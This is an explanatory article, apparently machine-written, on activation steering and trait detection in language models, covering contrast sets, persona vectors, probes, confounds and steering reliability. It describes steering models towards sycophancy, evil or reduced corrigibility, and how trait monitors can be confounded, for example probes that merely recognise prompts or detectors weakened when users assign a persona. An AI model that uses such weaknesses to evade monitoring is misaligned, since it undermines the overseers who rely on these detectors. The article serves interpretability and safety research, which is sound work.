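# Steering a language model's behaviour with interpretability tools before its mechanisms are fully understood

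## Steering a model that is not yet understood: the basic ideas

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. It comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but requires much less understanding than interpretability originally aimed to provide. For example, a developer who wants shorter answers may be able to get them by finding a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when answers are long and weakening it, without first working out what makes the model stop writing.

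Researchers do not yet know whether a developer can measure and adjust a broad trait of a model, such as how helpful, wordy or cautious its answers are, without knowing how the model produces that trait. The practical value of this kind of steering depends on the answer.

### The numbers inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current lists, partly by drawing on earlier tokens, and adds the result to each token's list. Each list is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Its state for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last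 layer, the model converts the total into next-token probabilities.

Later layers read the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to, so a change made partway through the model carries through to the output. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write information into small parts of this stream and that later layers read it from there. Steering adds an extra signal to the same stream.

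An activation in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version and 1,600 in the largest. Such a list is also a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, which is why researchers talk about directions. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Because this direction has length 1, the dot product is how far the activation extends along it. Doubling the activation to (6, 2) doubles the dot product to 5.2, although the arrow still points the same way. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths. It is about 0.82 for both activations, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

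### Concepts as directions

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors an early language model had learned, subtracting "queen" from "king" gave nearly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts also correspond to directions in the activations of whole models, and that the more strongly a concept is present in a text, the further the activation lies along its direction.

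The plausibility of the linear representation hypothesis depends on how broadly it is stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which models represent every concept as a direction, from a weak one, in which they represent some concepts that way. The strong version is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as a concept it doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers state it for one concept, at one layer of one model, on one dataset.

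How a concept is defined can greatly affect whether it is found. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then fitted probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. Probes for black against white stones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for the current player's stones against the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The model did represent the board, but by player rather than by colour, which the researchers had tried first.

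The mathematical arguments for why training should produce directions cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. Steering therefore relies on a regularity that people have observed many times but cannot yet derive. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that this regularity is enough, and that approximate directions will do as long as adding to them changes behaviour predictably. This seems the right standard for a developer, though it requires separate evidence for each trait.

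The usual way to find a direction takes one subtraction. The developer collects a contrast set, two groups of texts of which one shows the trait and the other does not, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. The difference of means is

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it).

To steer, the developer adds a multiple of v to each activation x as the model runs:

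x ← x + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes against the trait. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives both formulas in this form as the standard method. Averaging cancels random variation within the two groups but leaves any other difference between them, so if the wordy examples are all about history, v will point partly towards history.

### Where steering vectors came from

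The term "steering vector" began with a narrower meaning. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for a vector that would make GPT-2 produce one exact sentence. They started with random numbers and adjusted them by gradient descent, a step-by-step search, to make the sentence as probable as possible without changing the model's weights. These vectors recovered their sentences almost perfectly when injected at layer 6 or 7 of 12, but almost never when injected just before the output.

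The same paper then tried a method closer to present practice. It averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference at several strengths. When steered towards the negative, "the taste is excellent!" did not change at strengths 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.5 it became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 "the taste is unpleasant." This pattern is familiar to anyone who has steered a model. Low strengths have no visible effect, and higher ones change the output but may also break the text.

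In a 2019 forerunner of this work, Subramani and colleagues steered LSTMs, an older kind of language model. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, recalls that their vectors could make the models produce even random strings of up to 28 tokens, almost without error. The models presumably did not have a separate concept for each random string, so a vector can control the output without corresponding to anything the model normally uses.

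Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the search in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. It then scales the difference and adds it to the model's activations on a new prompt. Adding the love-minus-hate vector changed GPT-2's continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL raised the share of outputs containing wedding words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

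Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extended this work to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and many other concepts, and combined reading these concepts with controlling them. Most later work builds on contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so they used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed a behaviour and the other with the letter that did not. They averaged the differences in activations at that letter and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. One of their seven behaviours was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When asked about eating only dessert at every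 meal, the model called it a great idea if the vector was added, but explained why it could not recommend the diet if the vector was subtracted.

### Two supporting tools

A script can measure verbosity by counting words, but most traits, such as sycophancy, can't be measured this way. Researchers therefore use a judge model, a second language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question. Judges commonly score coherence as well, meaning whether the answer is still fluent and relevant, because an incoherent answer can still score high on the trait. For example, "bitter taste is bitter" is negative but not coherent. Panickssery and colleagues kept their steering strengths low after both GPT-4's ratings and human reading showed that larger ones made the text worse.

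To build a contrast set, a developer must already have a trait in mind, but training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from the activations themselves, without labels. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is active, so the names are guesses. Each feature has a direction, so a developer can also steer with it. For example, when researchers turned up a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron was active for cats' faces and for car fronts.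 In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that researchers misread much of that evidence and can understand most neurons directly. If this working hypothesis holds up, sparse autoencoders would be convenient but not necessary.

### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Developers could already change a model's behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning it. A prompt changes the input, while fine-tuning trains the model further and changes its weights, the fixed numbers it uses to process every input. Steering changes neither the input nor the weights, but the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes from them. This makes steering easy to adjust or turn off between requests, whereas fine-tuning, as Ostermann and colleagues note, is hard to reverse.

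Prompting, activation steering and weight editing overlap. A prompt also shifts the activations of the tokens that follow it, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes an activation update as a very small weight update confined to one direction. Permanently adding the same vector at the same layer would amount to editing a constant in the model.

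Steering differs from prompting, however, in the internal states it can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts can reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and shifting one of these points by v will practically never land on another. The theorem covers only exact matches, which two different prompts don't produce either, and it does not rule out a prompt that yields the same visible text as steering. But steering does put the model into states that training never did, so good behaviour under ordinary prompts is weak evidence of good behaviour under steering.

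### What a direction leaves unexplained

Fully understanding a model's mechanisms would mean knowing its components and how they interact to produce its behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this as the historical aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which has since shifted its priorities towards nearer-term safety work. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compare reaching full understanding to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

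A developer who has only a direction for verbosity does not know from it which components write to it, what in the question activates them, which later layers depend on it, or whether the model has another way to produce a long answer. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger goal of understanding mechanisms because a mechanism makes it far easier to figure out what is going on. Zou and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully explain a network in terms of its circuits, even in principle, and prefer to study representations at their own level, much as one can study temperature without following every molecule. A developer can steer a model without settling that dispute, but must find out by experiment what they could have predicted from a mechanism.

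The experiments have to support three separate claims, which a good demonstration of steering tends to blur together.

A trait can be detected if a probe, or a plain reading along a direction, predicts it from activations with tolerable error. It can be changed if moving activations along the direction produces the matching change in the answers. Lee and colleagues insist on this distinction because a model may carry information that it does not use to produce its output. Changing a trait does not establish that it can be detected either, as the random strings showed.

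The remaining claim is that a developer can rely on the change to hold for new questions, in long answers and at the chosen strength, without unacceptable side effects. The evidence for this is mixed. When Panickssery and colleagues tested the larger of their two Llama 2 models, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction from developers) raised the average probability of the answer showing that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding a sycophancy vector made by the same method slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. Their assessment was favourable overall, but they list reliability, long answers and unfamiliar inputs among the things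 that must improve before the methods are usable in practice.

How much a developer can expect from steering also depends on the kind of change they want. Verbosity is a coarse trait that varies in amount, so one number can describe the request. "Be cautious only when the question is medical" involves a relation between two concepts, in which a medical topic triggers caution. Other relations, such as one concept containing another, raise geometric questions that a single direction does not settle.

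The arithmetic shows why the conditional request is harder. Take u as the direction of v at length 1. After steering, the reading along u is

(x + αv) · u = x · u + α‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The added term does not contain x. A question about drug doses and a question about pancakes get exactly the same push towards caution. Later layers may respond to that push differently in the two cases, but the developer has not arranged for them to. To get the condition, the developer needs something further, such as a detector for medical questions that decides when to add the vector, and that detector can make mistakes of its own.

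## Finding a trait in a model's activations and testing the detector

A trait detector can consist of one direction and one cut-off. The developer measures an activation along the direction and judges the trait present if the reading exceeds the cut-off. Finding the direction takes a single subtraction, so most of the work is choosing the texts and checking that the readings follow the trait rather than something that happened to accompany it.

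### The persona vectors pipeline

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline for finding such directions. The developer supplies a trait's name and a plain-language description. The pipeline generates prompts that draw out the trait and its opposite, then returns a direction, which Anthropic calls a persona vector. Anthropic tested the pipeline on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Other groups have since rebuilt the pipeline and described what each step involves.

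The developer first writes down what counts as the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) leaves open what a persona really is and defines each one by a description and a rubric that a judge model uses to score answers from 0 to 100. If a rubric for caution is vague enough to reward both refusing and hedging, the examples will mix the two, and the direction computed from them will be an average of both behaviours.

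The next step is to build the contrast set. *Neural Transparency* (2025) studied an interface that shows people what personality their custom chatbot is likely to have. For each trait, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote 40 questions and five pairs of opposing system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before a conversation. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and its opposite asked for detachment, and one question was how to support a friend who had just lost a job. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered every question under every prompt, which gave 5 × 2 × 40 = 400 answers per trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, for 100 answers per persona.

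Models do not always do what a system prompt asks, so a judge model filters the answers. *Neural Transparency* used GPT-4.1-mini to score each answer, and kept answers to the positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to the negative prompts that scored below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also required coherence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a version that discards refusals too. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which looks for altruism, keeps a pair only if both answers pass. Dropping whole pairs seems safer, because dropping single answers may leave the two groups with different questions, and the direction will then partly reflect the questions.

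Every later step depends on the judge. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the pipeline on 53 traits, including loquacity, risk aversion and epistemic humility, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the judge. To check the judge, they had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the same steered answers from a third model, so that neither scored its own answers. The two sets of scores followed similar curves for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. This is somewhat reassuring, but those traits are blatant. For a subtler trait such as risk aversion, a developer would do well to score a sample of answers themselves and compare their scores with the judge's.

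Sometimes a model produces no examples to judge. The model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any when the system prompt contained the word "evil", which left one side of the contrast set empty. Zeng and colleagues got a working vector only by extracting it from a fine-tuned variant of the model. A developer who needs examples of reckless answers from a safety-trained model may have the same problem.

The developer runs the model on each remaining answer and averages the activations over the answer's tokens, separately at every layer. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists two alternatives, the average over the prompt's tokens and the prompt's last token alone, but uses the answer average in its experiments. Leaving out the system prompt's tokens reduces the effect of its wording on the average but doesn't remove it, because the answer's activations still depend on the system prompt. The direction may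 therefore partly reflect the fact that the model was asked to show the trait. To check for this, the developer can run the same answers through the model without the system prompts and see whether they get a similar direction.

Subtracting the two averages gives one candidate direction per layer, so the developer has to pick a layer. *Persona Matters* uses a layer in the middle of the model. *Neural Transparency* compared layers by how well readings matched the intended strength of a trait and settled on layer 20. Nobody has a rule that works everywhere, so it is best to choose the layer by experiment, on texts that are not reused in the final test.

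That final test needs new text, which can differ from the extraction prompts to varying degrees. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) sets aside 50 prompts, including some that resemble the extraction prompts, some that change the topic and some that change the genre. If a detector passes only on the prompts that resemble the extraction prompts, that does not yet show that it detects the trait.

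### A reading worked out with numbers

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and a developer wants to detect wordy answers. The average activation is (4, 1, 5) for wordy answers and (1, 1, 1) for terse ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Along this direction, the wordy average is 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the terse average is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The midpoint, 3.9, is a natural cut-off. A new activation of (2, 3, 2) gives 1.2 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.8, which is below 3.9, so the detector classifies the answer as not wordy. The activation's middle value, 3, has no effect because the two groups had the same average there.

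Whether 3.9 is a good cut-off also depends on how widely readings scatter around the averages. Each average is 2.5 from the cut-off. If the readings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 0.6 per cent of them fall on the wrong side. With a standard deviation of 5, about 31 per cent do.

Even the detector with a 0.6 per cent error rate can raise many false alarms when a trait is rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers were wordy, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 61 of the other 9,900, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A developer could raise the cut-off to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real cases.

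### Reading a trait before the answer

A detector is most useful if it can give a warning before the model starts writing. To test whether its detector could do this, Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, combined them with various questions, and measured the activations before the model began its answer. High readings tended to precede answers that showed the trait, and this held for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

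Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood one would expect in the answer. In one, the user announced that they had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers took emotion readings at the end of the user's message, at the colon after the word "Assistant" (the last token before the answer), and over the first 20 tokens of the answer. Readings at the colon correlated with those in the answer at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Eight messages is a small sample. The correlation also compares readings along the same directions, so it shows that an internal state carries over into the answer, but not whether a reader would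 notice the emotion in the text.

In *Neural Transparency*, the researchers had Claude Haiku write system prompts calling for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, then compared the requested level with the detector's reading at the prompt's last token. R², the share of variation that a straight line explains, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The researchers suspect that hallucination scored low because models produce it erratically on request. They also seem to have chosen the layer using the same 25 prompts per trait that they used for these scores, which would somewhat inflate the results.

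A more basic difficulty with experiments of this design is that a system prompt asking for evil will probably raise both the reading and the evil in the answer. A detector could then do well just by recognising the instruction, which the developer could have read without it. A more informative experiment would keep the system prompt fixed and test whether the readings predict which answers will show the trait. This is also closer to a monitor's job, since a deployed chatbot typically runs for long periods under one system prompt.

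### Choosing between kinds of detector

The difference of means uses two averages and ignores how the examples scatter around them. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the scatter by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how much the activation's numbers vary and vary together within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

In the example above, suppose the three numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the third with a variance of 16. Correcting for variance changes the difference from (3, 0, 4) to (3, 0, 0.25). The averages differ more in the third number than in the first, but the third is so noisy that it contributes little to the corrected direction.

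A logistic probe reaches a direction by training. It computes a probability that the trait is present,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is near 1 for examples with the trait and near 0 for the rest.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared all three methods on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the difference of means, while the other two methods, both trained classifiers, found directions with little or no overlap. But Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on those same activations. When each activation has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even randomly assigned ones. Showing that a probe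 has found the trait therefore requires measuring its accuracy on new examples.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on new examples and included probes trained on sparse autoencoder features in the comparison. They used 113 datasets, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B, for tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. For each task, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the two groups of examples and trained a logistic probe on only those features. They hoped that a few meaningful features would be less likely to mislead a probe than thousands of raw activation values.

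Kantamneni and colleagues found little benefit from feature-based probes. They used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, with and without these probes among the options. When data was plentiful, the feature-based probes won on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them as an option slightly lowered overall performance. They brought no average gain when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test text changed, such as to another language.

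Feature labels can help people spot mistakes in a probe. One probe was supposed to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight main features had a label about materials for scientific experiments. Nobody can spot a mistake like that in a list of raw weights. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on altered text by 0.024. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal much the same problems in a dataset.

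The number of training examples also affects how well a probe works. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) simulated the search for a rare misbehaviour, using spam detection in Gemma-2-9B and dishonesty detection in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With one to ten positive examples, training on every available negative example instead of an equally small number raised AUC by about 0.05 on average for the five best probes. With 50 or more positives, the advantage almost disappeared.

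A logistic probe tested on held-out data is a sensible default if the developer only wants to detect a trait. Difference of means is useful if the developer also wants to steer, because it gives the steering vector directly. However, a direction that detects a trait well may still have no influence on it.

### Confounds

A confound is anything besides the trait that differs between the two groups of texts. The three-number model shows how much harm a confound can do when, as in the earlier example, the wordy texts are all about history. If the second number measures how much an answer is about history, the wordy average might be (4, 13, 5) instead of (4, 1, 5), while the terse average stays at (1, 1, 1). The difference is then (3, 12, 4), with length 13, and the midpoint between the two averages' readings is about 8.0.

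| New answer | Activation | Clean direction, cut-off 3.9 | Confounded direction, cut-off 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy, not about history | (4, 1, 5) | 6.4: wordy | 3.4: not wordy |
| Terse, about history | (1, 13, 1) | 1.4: not wordy | 12.5: wordy |

The confounded detector gets both answers wrong, but it would pass any test that used only further examples of wordy history and terse chat about other things.

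Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering and detection methods, and sorted the example instructions into five topic groups. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size took about 90 per cent of its examples from one group. A direction based on averages from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for about 72 per cent (0.849 squared) of its squared length. Steering with this direction scored 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the direction from the natural mix.

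When the researchers removed the topic part, the score recovered to 0.583. If u is the topic direction at length 1, the repair is

v ← v − (v · u)u.

In the three-number model, u is (0, 1, 0), and the formula turns (3, 12, 4) back into (3, 0, 4). To use the formula, the developer has to know about the confound and have labels for it. Xenos and colleagues also offer a method that needs no topic labels, though it does need labelled examples of several other concepts for comparison. It keeps only the part of the direction along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed set.

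Topic is one of the easier confounds to notice, but the wording of a prompt pair can introduce several less obvious ones at once. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses one pair to isolate formality. The formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the informal prompt asks for a text message to a friend about the quarter. The requested messages also differ in medium, reader and probably length.

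A direction can also pick up the answer labels instead of the trait. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A researcher looking for a direction for good reasoning might subtract the model's mean activation on failures from its mean activation on successes. If most failures belong to one class, the resulting direction will mostly point from one answer label to the other. Using the main direction of variation among the contrasts instead of the difference of means did not help, which makes sense because the imbalance is in the examples. Taking equal numbers of successes and failures from each class, or swapping the labels in half the examples, addresses the cause.

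In *Neural Transparency*, shorter system prompts gave larger readings than longer ones with the same meaning. Model-written text can also confound a detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam, and doubling the positive examples with this text helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Performance dropped at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes had started to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. The persona vectors pipeline uses model-written text throughout, but it is better protected from this problem because the same model writes both sides of the contrast.

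The general defence is to make the two groups differ only in the trait. Using the same questions for both groups removes many of the other differences. *Anatomy of Post-Training* uses a pool of 240 questions, ranging from ethics to technical explanation and everyday advice, so that no subject dominates.

### One trait, several directions

Even careful contrast sets can give different directions for the same behaviour. Braun built prompts for the same 36 behaviours from three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Each prompt used one, two or all three of these, making seven kinds of prompt. For a single behaviour, the directions from different kinds had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

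Part of the reason is that Braun recorded the activation at the answer token when the prompt had a filled-in answer, but at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to choose, when it didn't. The model computes different things at those two points, and the result of the subtraction includes some of each.

Two directions for a trait can both be right even if their cosine similarity is low. Suppose the trait contributes (1, 0, 0) to a difference, one kind of prompt adds a by-product of (0, 3, 0), and another adds (0, 0, 3). The resulting directions, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, although both contain the trait's full contribution. Results from real models are consistent with this. Braun's seven kinds of vector steered about equally well on average, and many pairs of kinds worked well on largely the same behaviours. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted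 persona vectors early in a model's training that still steered the finished model, although their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

Directions found with different kinds of prompt are not interchangeable, though. On individual questions, Braun found much weaker agreement between kinds of prompt, and some were negatively correlated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that different ways of eliciting a persona all give directions that work, but bring out different facets of it. A developer's caution direction therefore represents caution as one set of prompts elicited it.

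Collecting more pairs doesn't show which direction is best, because a direction can be very stable and still contain a confound. With filled-in answers, about 150 pairs were enough for most behaviours to give a vector whose cosine similarity with the 500-pair vector was at least 0.95. Prompts with instructions reached this level with as few as ten pairs. Repeated instruction wording could explain the faster convergence, since it would also make the differences within pairs agree with one another, and the resulting vectors steered no better.

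*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes when a prompt gives the model another persona, and that this affects how well probes work. Nearly all trait directions come from the default assistant persona, so users who get the model to play a character may weaken the detector. A developer should therefore test the detector with a few such characters before relying on it.

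### Testing whether the reading follows the meaning

Sofroniew and colleagues went further than most in ruling out confounds. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics. They then averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions.

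Readings along these directions still sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. The researchers therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components to account for half the variance and removed them from the emotion vectors, using the same subtraction as for a known topic. Whatever varies in neutral text is presumably not emotion, so this method can help with confounds that nobody has thought of. It smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, but the study's main findings held without it, which suggests that the balanced stories had already removed most of the confounding.

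Anyone who applies the method to another trait has to choose texts that are neutral about that trait. Ordinary transcripts may be neutral about fear, but they vary a lot in length and padding, so removing their main components from a verbosity vector could remove the part that represents verbosity.

The researchers then tested the vectors on prompts with almost identical wording but very different meanings. In one example, a user says they feel great, have just taken a dose of Tylenol and have no more pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening.

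In the early layers, the "terrified" reading showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, where the model had combined the dose with the rest of the message, the reading was higher for 8,000 milligrams, and the gap was still pronounced just before the answer. Both versions had the same topic, length and cheerful tone, so none of these can explain the gap. The lack of a clear difference in early layers is also evidence against the digit 8 alone raising the reading.

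The user in the message is not terrified, and Sofroniew and colleagues think the reading reflects an assessment of the situation rather than the speaker's feelings. That assessment could be closer to "this is dangerous" than to "this is frightening", and this test doesn't distinguish the two. Doing so would take further pairs in which how dangerous the situation is changes but how frightening it is doesn't, or the reverse.

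Almost the same test could work for a caution detector, using doses above and below the safe limit. The detector's reading should jump at the limit rather than rise gradually with the dose. A verbosity detector needs a different test, using two equally long answers to the same question, one full of padding and the other full of detail that the user asked for. If both get the same reading, the detector is only measuring length.

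## Changing a trait while the model is running

A direction that detects a trait well may have little effect when a developer steers with it. It may track a confound, or later layers may not use it.

### When a good detector makes a poor steering vector

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested steering on the open model Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which worked as an agent with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user questions. Yap trained probes for five traits on sparse autoencoder features and converted each probe's weights into a steering vector. The probes for risk calibration (roughly, boldness under uncertainty) and eagerness to use tools came from the same autoencoder at the same layer and predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792).

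The two vectors had very different effects on 50 test tasks. At strength 3, the tool-use vector raised the average number of tool calls per task from 1.34 to 4.26, most of them web searches. The risk vector reduced the number of questions to the user, but the model did not replace them with other actions. It called no tools in 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 38 per cent without steering.

Adding the risk direction clearly had some effect, so Yap's description of it as causally inert is a little strong. But adding it did not make the model bolder or more careful, despite the probe's high R². The probe was trained on prompts written to bring out bold or cautious behaviour, so it may simply have learned to recognise those prompts.

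Similarly, a feature that is highly active when a trait is present may have little effect when used for steering. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for features of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One feature was active in 88.4 per cent of descriptions of conscientious reactions and only 9.6 per cent of descriptions of the opposite, and its average activity was almost 14 times higher in the conscientious descriptions. Yet steering with it barely changed the text. At every strength from −1 to +1, the model wrote that in a complex situation it would "remain calm and focused". Steering with an extraversion feature that had a smaller contrast changed the model's answers from "kind and respectful" to "full of energy and enthusiasm".

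Zhang and colleagues therefore tested every candidate feature by steering with it before accepting it. They used a judge model to screen the results. In a trial on 723 candidates, the judge accepted 286, but a panel of three psychologists agreed with only 103 of those.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a mathematical account of why some directions steer and others don't. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push v, this probability changes by approximately

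σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here the matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens. The vector r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The correlation and the standard deviations σ weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push affects the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.1 when P is 0.01. Other things being equal, the same push has about a fifth as much effect in the second case as in the first. The third factor, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

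In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the added probability went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 per cent. Moderate steering therefore seems mostly to raise the probability of text the model might have written anyway.

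Capacity helps to explain why probes in particular steer poorly. The output was sensitive to an effective number of directions equal to only about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and a probe can use the rest. When Shafran and Geva confined probes to high-capacity directions, steering scores improved by a median of 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. However, these probes often did no better than the plain difference of means, so a developer who already has that may gain little. The formula also suits concepts that show up in particular words, whereas caution may appear in how a whole answer is organised.

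It may be possible to detect some properties in a model without being able to produce them by steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct, and seven attempts to turn it into a steering direction. The attempts changed the outputs, but not as intended. The evaluations were small, but the result is plausible because a signal that the model has found the answer need not contain the answer.

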